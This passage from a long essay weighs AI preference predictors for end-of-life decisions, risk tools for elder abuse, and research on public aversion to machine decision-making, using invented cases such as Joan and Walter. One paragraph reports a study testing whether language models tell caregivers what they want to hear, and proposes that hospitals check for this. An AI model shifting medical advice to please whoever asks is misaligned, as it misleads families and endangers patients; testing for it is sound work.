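Relatives may find a percentage hard to argue with, and several critics of the P4 worry that they would feel obliged to follow its prediction, or to prove it wrong before anyone would listen to them. Earp and colleagues would make the tool optional for families, unless the patient was known to have wanted it, and would keep relatives and doctors responsible for the decision. They say families already have to justify their views when doctors disagree with them. A conflicting prediction might help by prompting a son to ask whether he is describing his mother's wishes or his own.

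One reviewer of the paper by Earp and colleagues was not convinced that the tool would stay optional in practice, and called it "sort of a Pandora's box". Once a hospital has the software, a daughter who declines to use it may seem to be avoiding the answer. Earp and colleagues accept the risk and propose starting with small studies in which researchers ask families whether they felt pressure to defer to the tool.

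Another critic, Riddle, raises the opposite objection. If a predictor is valuable because panic at the bedside doesn't affect it, then leaving a panicking person in charge loses that value. Earp and colleagues call this a false choice, since a prediction can improve a decision without controlling it. They concede that keeping clinicians involved might lose some benefits of full automation.

Families might reasonably accept that loss to keep making the decision themselves. A predictor can relieve a daughter of the feeling that everything depends on her, which Earp and colleagues count among its main benefits. It could also leave her feeling guilty if she overrules it. No trial has yet followed families through a real decision with one of these tools, so we don't know which effect would be stronger.

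### Patients with thin records and no relatives

These systems are still research proposals. Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad, who works at the University of Washington and Harborview Medical Center in Seattle, studies them under the name "AI surrogates". In *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (October 2025), he wrote that no such system was yet in clinical use. He wants them to advise clinicians and never to decide, and says hospitals should not use them if testing shows they are unsafe or untrustworthy. Earp and colleagues had not finished or formally tested a P4 when they published their 2026 reply. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, one of Earp's co-authors, owns a company called Patient Preference Predictors.

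Ahmad is mainly concerned about whom the records represent. Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order, which tells staff not to try to restart the heart. Some of that difference reflects what patients want, and some reflects mistrust or doctors' failure to discuss the subject with them. A model trained on past orders would learn the difference but not its causes. Forcing the model to recommend such orders equally often for every group could be just as wrong, because it would override real differences in what people value.

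He also argues that designers should penalize a system more for wrongly withholding resuscitation than for wrongly recommending it, because the family and doctors can still reconsider a recommendation to resuscitate but can't reverse a death. By that standard, the six decisions in which the Singapore system withheld resuscitation that people wanted are worse than the 13 in which it chose resuscitation that they had refused. That seems right for a patient who might recover. For someone near death, unwanted resuscitation can mean spending her last days on the ventilator she had hoped to avoid, which can't be undone either.

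The case for a predictor may be strongest for patients who have nobody to decide for them. Six of the 15 people in Singapore could not name anyone they would trust to do so. When such a patient loses capacity, the decision may fall to doctors or a public guardian who has never met her. Close relatives are right about a patient's wishes two thirds of the time, but a predictor would not be replacing a relative here. Earp and colleagues find it hard to imagine a better way to estimate what these patients would have wanted.

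A wrong prediction would also be hardest to catch when a patient has nobody close to her. No relative could object that she changed her mind after her sister's illness. Nobody close to her could give permission to search her messages, so the hospital might have to rely on demographic data or public posts. And if the hospital needs the bed, it could benefit from a prediction that she would refuse treatment. Earp and colleagues say that hospitals would need safeguards for these patients, who are especially vulnerable. At a minimum, someone independent of the treating team should see the evidence behind the prediction and be able to reject it. With that protection, a guardian who knows nothing about a patient would be better off with a prediction than without one, but letting the prediction decide would remove the only person left who could question it.

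### Joan and her daughters

Suppose the ethics committee at Joan's hospital could use both kinds of tool. A survey-based predictor estimates a 72 percent chance that Joan would refuse a ventilator. Carol says this confirms what she has been telling everyone. But Denise claims that her mother is different from most women in her position, and the survey can't show whether she is.

A personalized model might have little data on Joan, who is 82 and may have said most of what mattered to her aloud. Suppose a search finds two messages. After her husband's funeral she wrote to her sister, "Never let them do that to me." Four years later, with her memory already failing, she wrote, "Not much of a life, but I like my mornings." Each daughter could then quote Joan in support of her own view. The committee would know that Carol probably remembers the bedside remark accurately, and that Joan later found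 some pleasure in a life she might once have dreaded.

A model that reduced the two messages to one probability would conceal this change. Ahmad uses the term "frozen self" for a system's error of treating a patient's old values as her present ones. *Patient preference predictors revisited* similarly criticizes existing predictors for leaving out timing, setting and relationships. The P4's designers do say that doctors should ask patients without capacity about their current feelings, as far as the patients can express them. For Joan, that might mean watching how she responds to a hospital room as well as to breakfast at home.

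The daughters may also be reporting their own values without realizing it. *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (Psychiatric News, 2026) describes a study in which surrogates' own values, and their assumptions about life with dementia, seemed to influence whether they recommended life-sustaining treatment. Software could help by giving Carol and Denise the same evidence and asking each what would change her mind.

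It could also make matters worse if each daughter consulted a language model alone and got the answer she hoped for. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) describes a test for this that keeps the patient's case the same and varies what the caregiver asks for and how. The caregiver may express fear or guilt, or appeal to beliefs about responsible care, and in some versions asks for the worse of two options. A hospital could run the same kind of check before using a model in Joan's case, by entering the question once in Carol's words and once in Denise's. If the recommendation changed, the model would be responding to how the daughters asked rather than to the facts about their mother.

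If nobody can establish what Joan would have chosen, the decision is based on her best interests. *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* (Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes using preference predictions here too. This avoids much of the dispute about autonomy, because the prediction is used as evidence of what would be good or bad for Joan, not as a substitute for her own decision. If her records suggest that strangers and noise have always upset her, intensive care would probably be harder on her than on most people, whatever she would have said about ventilators.

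On this evidence, the committee could reasonably recommend that Joan stay at home with Denise and not be put on a ventilator, but still go to hospital briefly for something treatable. This would give each daughter part of what she asked for. The committee could not have worked this out from the 72 percent, or from a better number. It would reach this recommendation by asking what Joan enjoys now, what frightened her about her husband's death, and whether Denise can manage the nights.

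## Should an algorithm decide when to step in over suspected elder abuse?

Unlike Joan, Walter can still say what he wants, and he has told the caseworker to leave. If a court takes control of his money to protect him, it overrules Walter himself, whereas a court that removes four-year-old Danny to protect him overrules his mother.

Capacity can vary from day to day as well as from one decision to another. Walter could be confused by an infection on Monday and clear-headed again by Friday. *Developing an Actuarial Risk Assessment* (Johnson, Bogie and colleagues, 2010) also cites studies in which workers judged the same client's capacity differently.

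Greg, who is suspected of taking Walter's money, also brings him food. If Greg stops coming, Walter may go hungry, and the county has no foster family to offer him. A court might appoint a guardian, who might move him into a care home. Children in foster care are usually expected to return home, but a man of 84 who enters a care home may well die there. Of the 763 New Hampshire clients in Johnson and colleagues' study, 68 percent came to the agency's attention because of self-neglect, which involves no abuser.

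### What the existing tools decide

The tools fall into three groups: checklists and scores for protection agencies, models that search medical records, and alerts at banks. *SDM Model in Adult Protection* describes the first group. It comes from Evident Change, the nonprofit behind Structured Decision Making (SDM), the kind of checklist that Oregon adopted in child protection.

| Tool | What it helps someone decide | What stood for abuse in the data |
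|---|---|---|
| Intake checklist | Whether a caseworker should visit, and how soon | No training data: a worker compares the report with state criteria |
| Safety checklist | Whether the adult is in immediate danger | No training data: a caseworker answers set questions after a visit |
| Risk score | Whether to offer continuing help after an investigation | A new investigation or confirmed finding within six months |
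| Hospital model | Whether a doctor should ask about abuse | A diagnosis code, or a mention in the notes |
| Bank alert | Whether staff should look into a transaction | Activity that looked suspicious |

A fourth checklist helps the caseworker plan services. None of these tools covers whether the state should act against the adult's wishes, and Evident Change describes the safety checklist as leaving the final decision to the adult.

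Johnson and colleagues, working for the organization now called Evident Change, built the first statistical risk score for adult protection. Within six months, the New Hampshire agency confirmed new abuse or self-neglect for 2.0 percent of low-risk clients, 4.7 percent of moderate-risk clients and 14.7 percent of high-risk clients. The score separated the groups usefully, but the researchers tested it on the same clients they used to build it, so it would probably do worse on new ones. Even in the high-risk group, about 85 of every 100 clients had no new confirmed finding. Johnson and colleagues suggest using the score, among other uses, to decide when to make extra attempts to engage a high-risk client who refuses help.

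Minnesota requires its counties to use an intake checklist but lets them overrule it. Evident Change's *SDM Intake Post-Implementation Analysis* (2025) covers 15,590 reports about vulnerable adults over six months. Under the checklist, 68 percent qualified for a visit, but 40 percent got one after counties applied their own priorities. Reports about Black and white adults met the criteria at similar rates, but counties accepted 43 percent of those about white adults and 19 percent of those about Black adults. Some of this gap may reflect where people live. The State of Minnesota's *Evaluation Report of Adult Protective Services Standardized Intake Decision Tool* (2021) found a similar pattern with an older checklist, and noted that minority residents are concentrated in urban counties that turn away more reports. But the disparity also appeared within the two largest counties.

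A supporter of delegation could fairly say that human discretion caused the unequal treatment here. If counties had followed the checklist, they would have treated the groups almost alike. They would also have had to make 71 percent more visits, and they may have overruled the checklist because they lacked the staff.

The checklist's answer also depends on the worker who fills it in. In Evident Change's *SDM APS Safety Assessment Inter-Rater Reliability Findings* (2026), 36 Minnesota workers and supervisors assessed the same written cases. On average, 90 percent gave the most common answer to a question about danger. Each question had only two possible answers, so this measure of agreement couldn't fall below 50 percent. Agreement was 99 percent on whether someone's money was in immediate danger, but 75 percent on whether a caregiver or service was failing to meet the adult's needs. In one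 case, the question about needs split them almost evenly, with 51 percent agreement. Walter's caseworker can see the withdrawals, but her colleagues might disagree about whether Greg looks after him well enough.

One written case described a 70-year-old who had burned out his stove, believed he owned a local restaurant and told the worker he was fine. All but one of the 35 participants saw at least one immediate danger. The test did not cover whether anyone should override him.

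### Learning from abuse that nobody reported

Most elder abuse never reaches an agency, so a model can learn only from the cases that someone reported. Gonzalez (2026), in *Many elder abuse cases go unreported in Michigan*, puts the number of older victims in that state at more than 73,000, most of whose cases go unreported.

In *Clinical Factors and Social Determinants of Health Predict Elder Mistreatment* (2025), Pappadis, Schlag and colleagues used insurance claims for 2.26 million Medicare patients to predict who would be diagnosed with mistreatment within two years. Only 4,648 were, or 0.2 percent. An ordinary logistic regression performed best, ahead of three machine-learning methods. It flagged 80 percent of the patients who got the diagnosis and 53 percent of those who didn't. Among 100,000 patients, it would flag about 53,000, of whom roughly 165 would go on to be diagnosed. Medicare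 already has a quality measure that encourages doctors to screen older patients every year, so a model that flags half of them saves little work.

Many of those apparent false alarms may be correct. Pappadis and colleagues cite an estimate that one in six older people experience mistreatment, about 80 times the share with a diagnosis. But because so few cases are diagnosed, the model may have learned what makes doctors suspicious. A test for sexually transmitted infection more than doubled the odds of a diagnosis, perhaps because the doctor who ordered it already suspected sexual abuse. A hip fracture more than halved the odds, which would be dangerous to rely on in an emergency room. Two of the codes the researchers counted as mistreatment, Z65.8 and Z65.9, cover general psychosocial problems that need not involve abuse.

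Clinicians' notes contain more information than billing codes. *The association between older adult abuse and emergency department attendance* (Sondh, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) used a small language model to search the records of 14,591 older patients of mental health services in South London. The model was trained on passages that two research assistants had labeled. In a test set, it found 91 to 96 percent of the relevant passages for emotional, financial and physical abuse, and 78 to 83 percent of its flags were right. It found only 55 percent of the passages about sexual abuse. Across all the records, it identified abuse in 8.4 percent of patients, but financial abuse in only 97 people. Software like this could show Walter's doctor a worrying remark that a nurse wrote down two years ago, but it can't find what nobody recorded. *Detecting Elder Abuse in an Italian Emergency Department*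 (2026) shows how much detection can depend on staff. All 67 cases at one hospital over six years came from staff who suspected abuse and activated a protocol, and a search of diagnosis codes and forensic records found no others.

Research on injuries often starts from firmer evidence of abuse than a billing code. The National Center on Elder Abuse (NCEA) describes a project to look for patterns in the Medicare claims of 204 victims whose physical abuse had been established in court. In *It's Actually Worse Than It Looks* (Yonashiro-Cho, Gassoumis and colleagues, 2019), forensic nurses examined 61 physically abused clients of protective services and 104 older people who had not been abused. But these groups are small and leave out abuse that nobody could prove. Radiologists can also look for injuries that don't fit the explanation given, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can help identify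 signs of elder abuse on imaging*, but Walter has no injury to examine.

Even with good records, abuse by someone else seems harder to predict than self-neglect. Washington State's social services department (DSHS) built models to predict who would be involved in a protection investigation. Its self-neglect models ranked pairs of people correctly at least 85 percent of the time, but its models for other allegations were significantly less accurate.

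### Alerts at the bank

Banks can see account activity that doctors and caseworkers usually can't. The Philadelphia Fed, a regional central bank, describes one California bank's alerts for new kinds of electronic transfer, rapidly falling balances and unusual cash withdrawals. Muckley, Pham and Ryan (2019), in *Can alert models for fraud protect the elderly clients*, used more than 250 million transactions from over 5 million accounts to improve such alerts for customers aged 70 and older. Their model predicts suspicious activity, which may turn out to be innocent. UCD's *Fraud Detection System to Protect Elderly People*, a summary from the lead researcher's university, reports that existing systems already flood banks with false alarms.

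A Texas team used 8,800 cases that adult protective services had confirmed, according to the National Institute of Justice. Its models could distinguish financial exploitation from other kinds of abuse, mainly by whether someone had misused the victim's assets, which is close to the definition of such exploitation. Since every case in the data involved abuse, the models can't show whether Greg is exploiting Walter or spending money that Walter wants him to have.

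An odd withdrawal could mean theft, generosity or dementia, and each calls for a different response. KFF Health News quotes a doctor who says that financial errors are often the first sign of dementia.

Many states let banks that suspect exploitation temporarily freeze transactions, according to *Elder Financial Exploitation*, a blog post by NICE Actimize, which sells fraud-detection software. If an alert triggers the freeze automatically, the bank has stepped in before anyone has spoken to the customer.

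### Nobody has measured whether older people end up better off

No published study appears to have measured what happened to older people after an agency, hospital or bank started using one of these tools. Research on elder abuse has no equivalent of the Colorado trial in child protection. Researchers at UCD say their bank project prevented abuse, but the published paper tests how well the model predicts suspicious activity, not whether using it prevents abuse.

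In 2021, evaluators in Minnesota tried to find out whether the older checklist led to valid decisions and fair access to services. They couldn't test validity because counties overruled the checklist so often, and only 21.8 percent of the adults whose cases counties accepted had any service on record. Evident Change has since suggested that the state check how many people turned away under county priorities are reported again. That would help, but an isolated man whom nobody reports again would be counted as a success even if he were being abused.

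Better data may come from the standard national note for suspected abuse that the Veterans Health Administration introduced in 2025. In *Leveraging Electronic Health Record Data From a Novel Standardized Note Template*, Kao, Mor and colleagues (2025) found 1,982 reports about older veterans in the pilot and first four months. The APS Technical Assistance Resource Center's *Predicting Risk of Adult Maltreatment* describes a federal plan to predict risk for communities first and for individuals only after validation. That order makes sense because a wrong forecast about Walter may bring a court case, which is more serious than the misdirected budget that may follow a wrong forecast about a county.

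### Choosing whom to visit and choosing whom to overrule

The argument for machine triage starts with the workload. *Reports of elder abuse in Missouri continue to rise* (Smith, 2026) says the state investigated more than 43,000 cases in a year, nearly 1,300 more than in the previous count. Agencies that can't visit everyone promptly have to rank reports, as child protection hotlines do, and staff in Minnesota's counties have done this unevenly. A mistaken visit also does less harm here than in child protection, because an adult with capacity can turn the investigator away and the matter may end there. These are reasonable grounds for letting software move reports up the queue, or even order a visit without a supervisor's approval.

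Closing a report is riskier because if nobody visits Walter, he is unlikely to complain and nobody will discover the mistake. An agency that wants software to close reports should still visit a random sample of the people whose reports it would have closed. The visits would catch some errors and start to provide the missing evidence about outcomes.

Coercion requires a different kind of evidence. A risk score is based on what happened to people with similar records, but a court that takes away Walter's control of his money has to find that Walter himself can't manage the decision. Even an accurate forecast that he had a 90 percent chance of losing his savings wouldn't show that, because he could understand the risk and still prefer to keep Greg.

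This argument would be stronger if people judged capacity reliably. Imagine 100 older adults who refuse help, 80 of them freely and with full understanding and 20 out of fear or confusion. An assessor who is right 80 percent of the time about each group would override 16 of the 20 who were afraid or confused, but also 16 of the 80 who weren't, so half of the people she overrode would have had the right to refuse. An AI system that asked everyone the same questions might do better, and a county could use one to prompt a second opinion when it disagreed with the caseworker. Before letting the system decide, the county would need to know how often it was right, but later events don't show whether someone refused freely.

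### What Walter's caseworker needs to find out

Greg has withdrawn about $3,750 a month. If an alert had sent the caseworker to Walter after two months instead of eight, the account would have held about $22,500 more. But software that searches for sudden changes might not have flagged the withdrawals, because they were steady and made with a card that Walter handed over. A high risk score could still give the caseworker a reason to go back after she has met Walter and he has turned her away.

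It wouldn't show her why he refuses. To find out, she has to see him without Greg, at a time of day when his mind is clear. Walter knows roughly what is left in the account, but she needs to learn whether he knows that $30,000 has gone, and what he thinks would happen if he asked for the card back. If he expects Greg to shout at him or stop bringing food, his refusal is less free than it sounded. Neither his getting the month wrong nor his fluent speech proves whether he has capacity. His weight loss may matter more, since it could mean that Greg isn't feeding him properly or that he has an illness that is also affecting his thinking.

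Walter seems to believe he has to choose between Greg and nobody. The caseworker can give him another option by arranging grocery deliveries and a weekly visitor, then ask again whether he wants Greg to keep the card. If he still does, she has much better grounds for believing him. A model working from his records would have treated his isolation as one more risk factor.

A system that favored safety would block the card now. Walter might then be unable to buy food, lose his only visitor and refuse to speak to the next person the county sent. A system that favored liberty would accept a refusal from anyone who could hold a conversation, even someone frightened of the person in the next room. Greg could then empty the account, and Walter would be on record as having declined services.

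The caseworker should probably leave the card working, ask Walter to accept a limit on withdrawals, and return within a few days with someone qualified to assess his capacity. She can easily lift a limit if she has misjudged him, but she may be unable to undo a move to a care home. If he has capacity and still says no, she will have to leave him with Greg, whatever his score.

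## Why do these decisions feel reserved for people?

Many people would object to a computer deciding what happens to Walter even if it made the same choice as his caseworker. They often object before they have an argument, and those who feel strongly give different reasons. Psychologists have run experiments to find out what causes the objection, and their results help us judge how much weight it deserves.

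### How practitioners put it

Brendel, the Harvard bioethicist, doubts that people would ever want to "give away our humanity" when the consequences are grave. In Harvard Gazette's *It’s inoperable cancer. Should AI make call about what happens next?*, she points out that a 5 percent chance of survival means something different for the victim of a violent assault than for someone who has been ill for years and doesn't want to go through it again. She also says AI has started to outperform doctors at diagnosis and prognosis, and she would welcome better forecasts for patients who have no family.

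In a Fox News essay, Anthony DiGiorgio and a fellow neurosurgeon reject a proposal for a chatbot that would speak for incapacitated patients. They argue that a surrogate's job is to judge and decide in circumstances the patient couldn't foresee, not to recite the patient's will. They also worry about old social media posts, hackers, and insurers who might adjust the software to favor cheaper care.

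In Undark's *Don't Ask AI to Make Life-and-Death Decisions*, computer scientist Samantha Kleinberg describes a professor who feared Alzheimer's disease and asked whether Kleinberg's algorithms could work out the best time to kill herself. Kleinberg answered that AI can't quantify the value of a single lived moment. She thinks people should learn to live with uncertainty instead of handing such questions to "an unfeeling AI model".

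Some of these objections concern faults that engineers might fix. But the neurosurgeons would probably still object to a secure chatbot with excellent data and no insurer behind it, because they think the surrogate should be a person. Experiments can separate the two kinds of objection by keeping the decision the same and changing only who makes it.

### The same decision from a person and a computer

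In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray gave online participants in the United States and Canada short stories about grave decisions. Half read that a person decided and half that a computer did. All of them then rated, from 1 to 5, how acceptable it was for that person or computer to decide. Each row below comes from a separate study of about 240 people.

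| Decision | Person decides | Computer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to release a prisoner on parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| The same surgery, and the child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |

The surgery could save a boy from paralysis but had a 5 percent chance of killing him, and nobody could reach his parents. Participants preferred the doctor to the computer even when the operation worked, so they weren't reacting only to a bad result, though some may have thought the computer had been lucky. When the boy died, they rated even the doctor below the midpoint of the scale.

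*Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments, with 5,837 participants, on decisions much closer to Joan's. The participants were in Finland, Czechia and Britain, according to the University of Turku's *People accept euthanasia decisions made by AIs less*. They approved less of withdrawing life support when an AI doctor made the decision than when a human doctor did. The gap appeared whether the AI advised or decided, but disappeared when the decision was to continue life support or when a conscious patient had asked to die.

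Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment on removing children from their homes. The nearest evidence is a group of studies on social welfare, in which people were more averse to AI than they were on average.

### What people think the machine lacks

One explanation is that people think a decision about someone's life requires a mind. Bigman and Gray's participants rated the parole computer at 2.7 out of 5 for its ability to think and plan and 1.2 for its ability to feel. The human committee scored nearly 4 on both. Participants who saw less of a mind in the decider also found its role less acceptable. This is only a correlation, and people who dislike the idea of a computer granting parole may rate it lower on everything else.

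An experiment with a human decision-maker gives better evidence. Bigman and Gray described a fictional officer, Colonel Jones, who had to decide whether to launch a drone strike that might kill civilians. Participants found it less acceptable for him to decide when they read that he had little capacity to think or little capacity to feel. So they were judging the computer by a standard they also applied to a person.

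Making the computer seem warmer did not clearly make it more acceptable. Its acceptability was 2.43 when it spoke in an expressive voice and claimed to have emotions, compared with 2.29 when it spoke in a flat voice, a difference that could easily be chance. But listeners barely believed the claim, rating its capacity for feeling at 1.95 out of 5, so the experiment can't show how they would treat a machine they thought really could feel.

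Another explanation is that people don't understand how the machine decides. Laakasuo and colleagues found that doubts about the AI's competence and its ability to explain itself partly accounted for the gap. But people may also overestimate how well they understand doctors, and *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) traced some of the resistance to this illusion. A patient's daughter can't directly observe how either the software or the cardiologist reaches a decision, although she can ask the cardiologist questions.

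Explanations make a machine more persuasive. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), which used 18 moral dilemmas, AI advice that came with reasons influenced people about as much as pressure from other people did. Advice without reasons had less effect. However, the participants kept the final say, and people can be persuaded by a system without accepting its right to decide.

Patients also worry that a machine will treat them as an average case. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge call this "uniqueness neglect" in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The more unusual people thought they were, the more they resisted medical AI. Their resistance disappeared when the researchers described the care as personalized, when the AI only supported a human provider, or when the patient was someone else.

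That last result makes uniqueness neglect an incomplete explanation for these cases. Bigman and Gray's participants objected to the computer even though they were judging what should happen to strangers, so they must have had some reason besides fear for their own special circumstances. They might have been suspicious of the machine's values. Myers and Everett, in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, studied 2,604 people and found that they expected AI advisers to aim for the best total outcome, even at one person's expense, and distrusted advisers who reasoned that way. Denise might fear that a hospital's system would weigh her mother's life against the next patient's need for the bed.

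The evidence that people object because they can't blame a machine is weaker. According to *Notes on Longoni et al (2019)*, a reader's summary, Longoni and colleagues tested whether patients preferred doctors because a doctor could relieve them of responsibility, and found that this did not explain their resistance to machines. But those patients were considering their own ordinary medical care, not a decision to end a parent's life support.

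*Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology*, a survey of radiology patients, suggests that many patients want a doctor to be responsible for decisions involving AI even though they don't believe doctors make fewer errors. In the survey, 36 percent thought AI would make fewer errors than doctors, 29 percent thought it would make more, and the rest were undecided. Yet 71 percent wanted the doctor to be responsible, and only 9 percent disagreed.

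### Mistakes count more heavily against a machine

Some of the aversion has nothing to do with morality. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict how well business students had done or how many airline passengers had left each American state. Some participants first saw a statistical model's forecasts and how far off they were. Participants could then bet on the model or on a human forecaster, in most of the studies themselves.

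The model was more accurate in all five studies, but people who had seen it make mistakes were less likely to choose it. Of the 741 people who saw both the model and the human perform, 83 percent saw the model do better, yet they were still among the least likely to choose it. Four studies compared people who saw the model do better with people who never saw it perform, and in three of them the first group was less likely to choose the model by a statistically significant margin. Seeing the human make larger mistakes did not significantly reduce the number of people who chose the human.

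A county that publishes its tool's errors could therefore lose public support for it, even if the tool makes fewer errors than county staff. For years, nobody counted the mistakes Allegheny's screeners made. A fair comparison would require publishing both error records, but this experiment suggests that even that might not persuade people.

### What makes people more willing

People usually accept AI more readily when a person stays in charge. Bigman and Gray asked 100 people who should decide about the boy's surgery. Four chose the computer, 32 chose the doctor alone, and 64 chose the doctor with the computer's advice. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combines 440 results from experiments with 76,142 people and finds the same pattern. People preferred humans to highly autonomous AI by 0.28 standard deviations, but when the AI had limited autonomy, the preference was only 0.05 and statistically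 indistinguishable from zero (published results tables, *Descriptive Statistics*). The life-support experiments are an important exception, because even an AI that only advised lowered approval.

Evidence that a computer is more accurate can also make people more willing to choose it, but the effect depends on how the evidence is presented. When the doctor and the computer both had a success rate of 75 percent, 7 percent of Bigman and Gray's participants chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95 percent, 72 percent chose it. In another version, each participant read about only the doctor or only the computer, along with the average doctor's success rate, and the higher rate made no significant difference. The doctor with a 75 percent success rate was rated slightly better than the computer with a 95 percent rate, though that difference could be chance.

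A dispute over the medical research reached a similar conclusion. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalyzed three of Longoni and colleagues' studies, in which people compared two providers on a seven-point scale where 4 meant no preference. When the AI was more accurate than the human, average ratings favored the AI, ranging from 4.64 to 5.97. Longoni and Bonezzi (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute*, replied that they had never said people always reject AI. They see resistance as one consideration that people weigh alongside cost and performance.

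This matters for the third premise of the argument from accuracy, that nothing outweighs a machine's advantage in avoiding errors. Most people seem to want a human to decide, but they would give that up for a large enough gain in accuracy. But they changed their minds after seeing two success rates side by side, and nobody can produce those rates for a decision like Joan's.

### Is the aversion fading?

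The preference for humans over AI seems to be weakening on average. In *Not all AI is created equal*, it fell from 0.42 standard deviations in studies from 2015 to 2019 to 0.12 in those from 2020 onward. People's beliefs changed more than their feelings. In the later studies, they rated AI about as highly as humans on questions such as competence, but they still felt worse about it and were less willing to use it.

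The decline may not extend to decisions like these. Across all years, the preference for humans was 0.40 in social welfare and 0.45 in law and public safety, compared with 0.19 in healthcare, though the social welfare figure comes from only 15 results. The latest studies date from 2023, before many people had much experience with language models.

A second review, *AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin et al., 2025), gives less reason to expect that familiarity will remove the aversion. It covers 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment. Otherwise they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations. The aversion was stronger in countries with high levels of education and internet use, where people should be more familiar with the technology, though those countries differ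 in many other ways.

*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports that most Americans surveyed did not oppose using AI, but that most of those who did would still oppose it even if it proved beneficial, though they typically gave practical reasons. In a later task where using AI would help them, participants whose opposition had been one standard deviation more moral in character used it 42 percent less. Someone who opposes delegating these decisions because the software is insecure may therefore still object to a more secure version.

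### What does the feeling prove?

A debunking account explains the feeling by causes that would produce it whether or not delegation is wrong. Possible causes include unfamiliarity and bias toward the status quo, and labels may matter too. *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* (Hedrih, 2025) describes a study whose participants couldn't tell a language model's medical answers from a doctor's and preferred the model's. Yet people find health advice more credible when it comes from a human nurse than from AI (Dolan, 2026, *People trust human nurses more than AI*).

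In 2006, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test, a way to look for status quo bias. Someone who thinks it would be bad to change something in one direction should consider changing it in the other. If both changes seem bad, she should explain why the present arrangement is best. An opponent of giving Allegheny's score more power could ask whether the county should stop showing it to screeners. She might have a good reason to keep the current arrangement, such as that the score improves screeners' choices but doesn't reflect the new allegation.

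In a more demanding version, a county has used software for 50 years to decide which children to remove, and the software's error rate is known. A reformer proposes giving the job to caseworkers, who will sometimes be tired and will treat similar families differently. If residents would be shocked by this, our own reaction to giving the job to software may owe a lot to habit. If many of them had always felt that something was missing, habit would be a poor explanation for our reaction.

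On the vindicating account, the feeling that these decisions are reserved for people responds to a real moral difference. Perhaps a person who takes a child away should be able to grasp what the mother is losing, or perhaps the mother is owed a decision from someone who can. The Colonel Jones experiment gives this view some support, because people wanted thought and feeling from a human decider as well. It doesn't prove that they were right to want them, since an unfeeling judge may be fairer than a compassionate one.

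The life-support experiments are harder for a simple debunking account to explain. An AI doctor is just as unfamiliar when it continues treatment as when it withdraws it, but people objected only to withdrawal, and they stopped objecting when a conscious patient had requested it. Both differences look morally relevant, since withdrawal can't be undone and a patient's request leaves less for the machine to decide. A defender of the debunking view could answer that people simply become more suspicious of anything strange when someone might die.

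Someone who opposes AI making these decisions regardless of the benefits isn't necessarily biased. Most people who oppose torture would still oppose it if it proved useful, and few would call that a bias. In *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, Oldemburgo de Mello (2026) accepts that this kind of opposition to AI could be reasonable, but asks whether it is.

Better evidence would come from people who have lived with these systems. If the aversion comes from habit, it should fade among families and staff after several years, even for the gravest decisions. If people are responding to a moral difference, the aversion should fade for forecasts and scheduling but persist for withdrawing life support, even among those who accept that the machine is more accurate. It should also persist after people learn how inconsistent human decisions are. That pattern would not prove that the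 moral difference is real, because a bias can also persist, but it would rule out the easiest ways of dismissing the feeling.

In the meantime, a hospital has practical reasons to take the feeling seriously. Families who distrust a decision may fight it or avoid the hospital next time, and Carol and Denise will have to live with the result. But a hospital isn't always right to follow a preference, even a strong and widely shared one. Some patients have refused doctors because of the doctors' race, and the patients' discomfort did not make those doctors unfit to treat them.

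Most of these experiments also asked bystanders. Researchers could ask parents the same questions after an investigation, and compare the answers of those who thought the caseworker treated them fairly with those of parents who didn't. Tess might want a person who can see how Danny runs to her at the end of the day. A mother who believes a caseworker took her children because she was Black may see much less value in having a person decide.

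## What makes a case a grey area, and can AI judge it?

People who want humans to make these decisions often say that the cases are grey areas and that a machine can't judge them. A case is a grey area when informed, careful people disagree about what to do. They may lack facts, care about things that conflict, or have to apply a vague legal standard. All three happen in the invented cases.

| | Joan | Danny | Walter |
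|---|---|---|---|
| Missing facts | How long she would live with and without hospital treatment | Whether Tess has gone back to treatment | Whether he knows that $30,000 is gone |
| Conflicting values | More time, or fewer frightening nights in the hospital | His safety, or staying with a mother who loves him | His savings, or his freedom to spend them on company |
| Vague standard | What counts as her "best interests" | What counts as "imminent danger" | How well he must understand a choice to have capacity for it |

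### What better prediction can settle

Better prediction can supply only the missing facts, and some of those require a visit or a phone call instead. A forecast can occasionally make a conflict of values irrelevant, though. If a ventilator would give Joan no extra time, Carol and Denise would have no reason to argue about how much discomfort extra time is worth, but they would still disagree if it would give her some.

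Suppose Denise's plan would give Joan four months with several hospital stays, and Carol's would give her two months at home. Most relatives who couldn't choose between these plans would still be torn if one of them offered an extra good day. That day would settle the matter if the plans were equally good, so their indecision suggests that they have no common scale for comparing time with comfort.

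Medical ethics doesn't supply such a scale. Its commonly used principles are respecting the patient's wishes (autonomy), doing good (beneficence), avoiding harm (nonmaleficence) and being fair (justice), but they aren't ranked. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, gave 25 American physicians 50 invented cases in which these principles conflicted. For each case, the physicians all read the same facts and chose between the same two options. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option got more than 70 percent of the votes.

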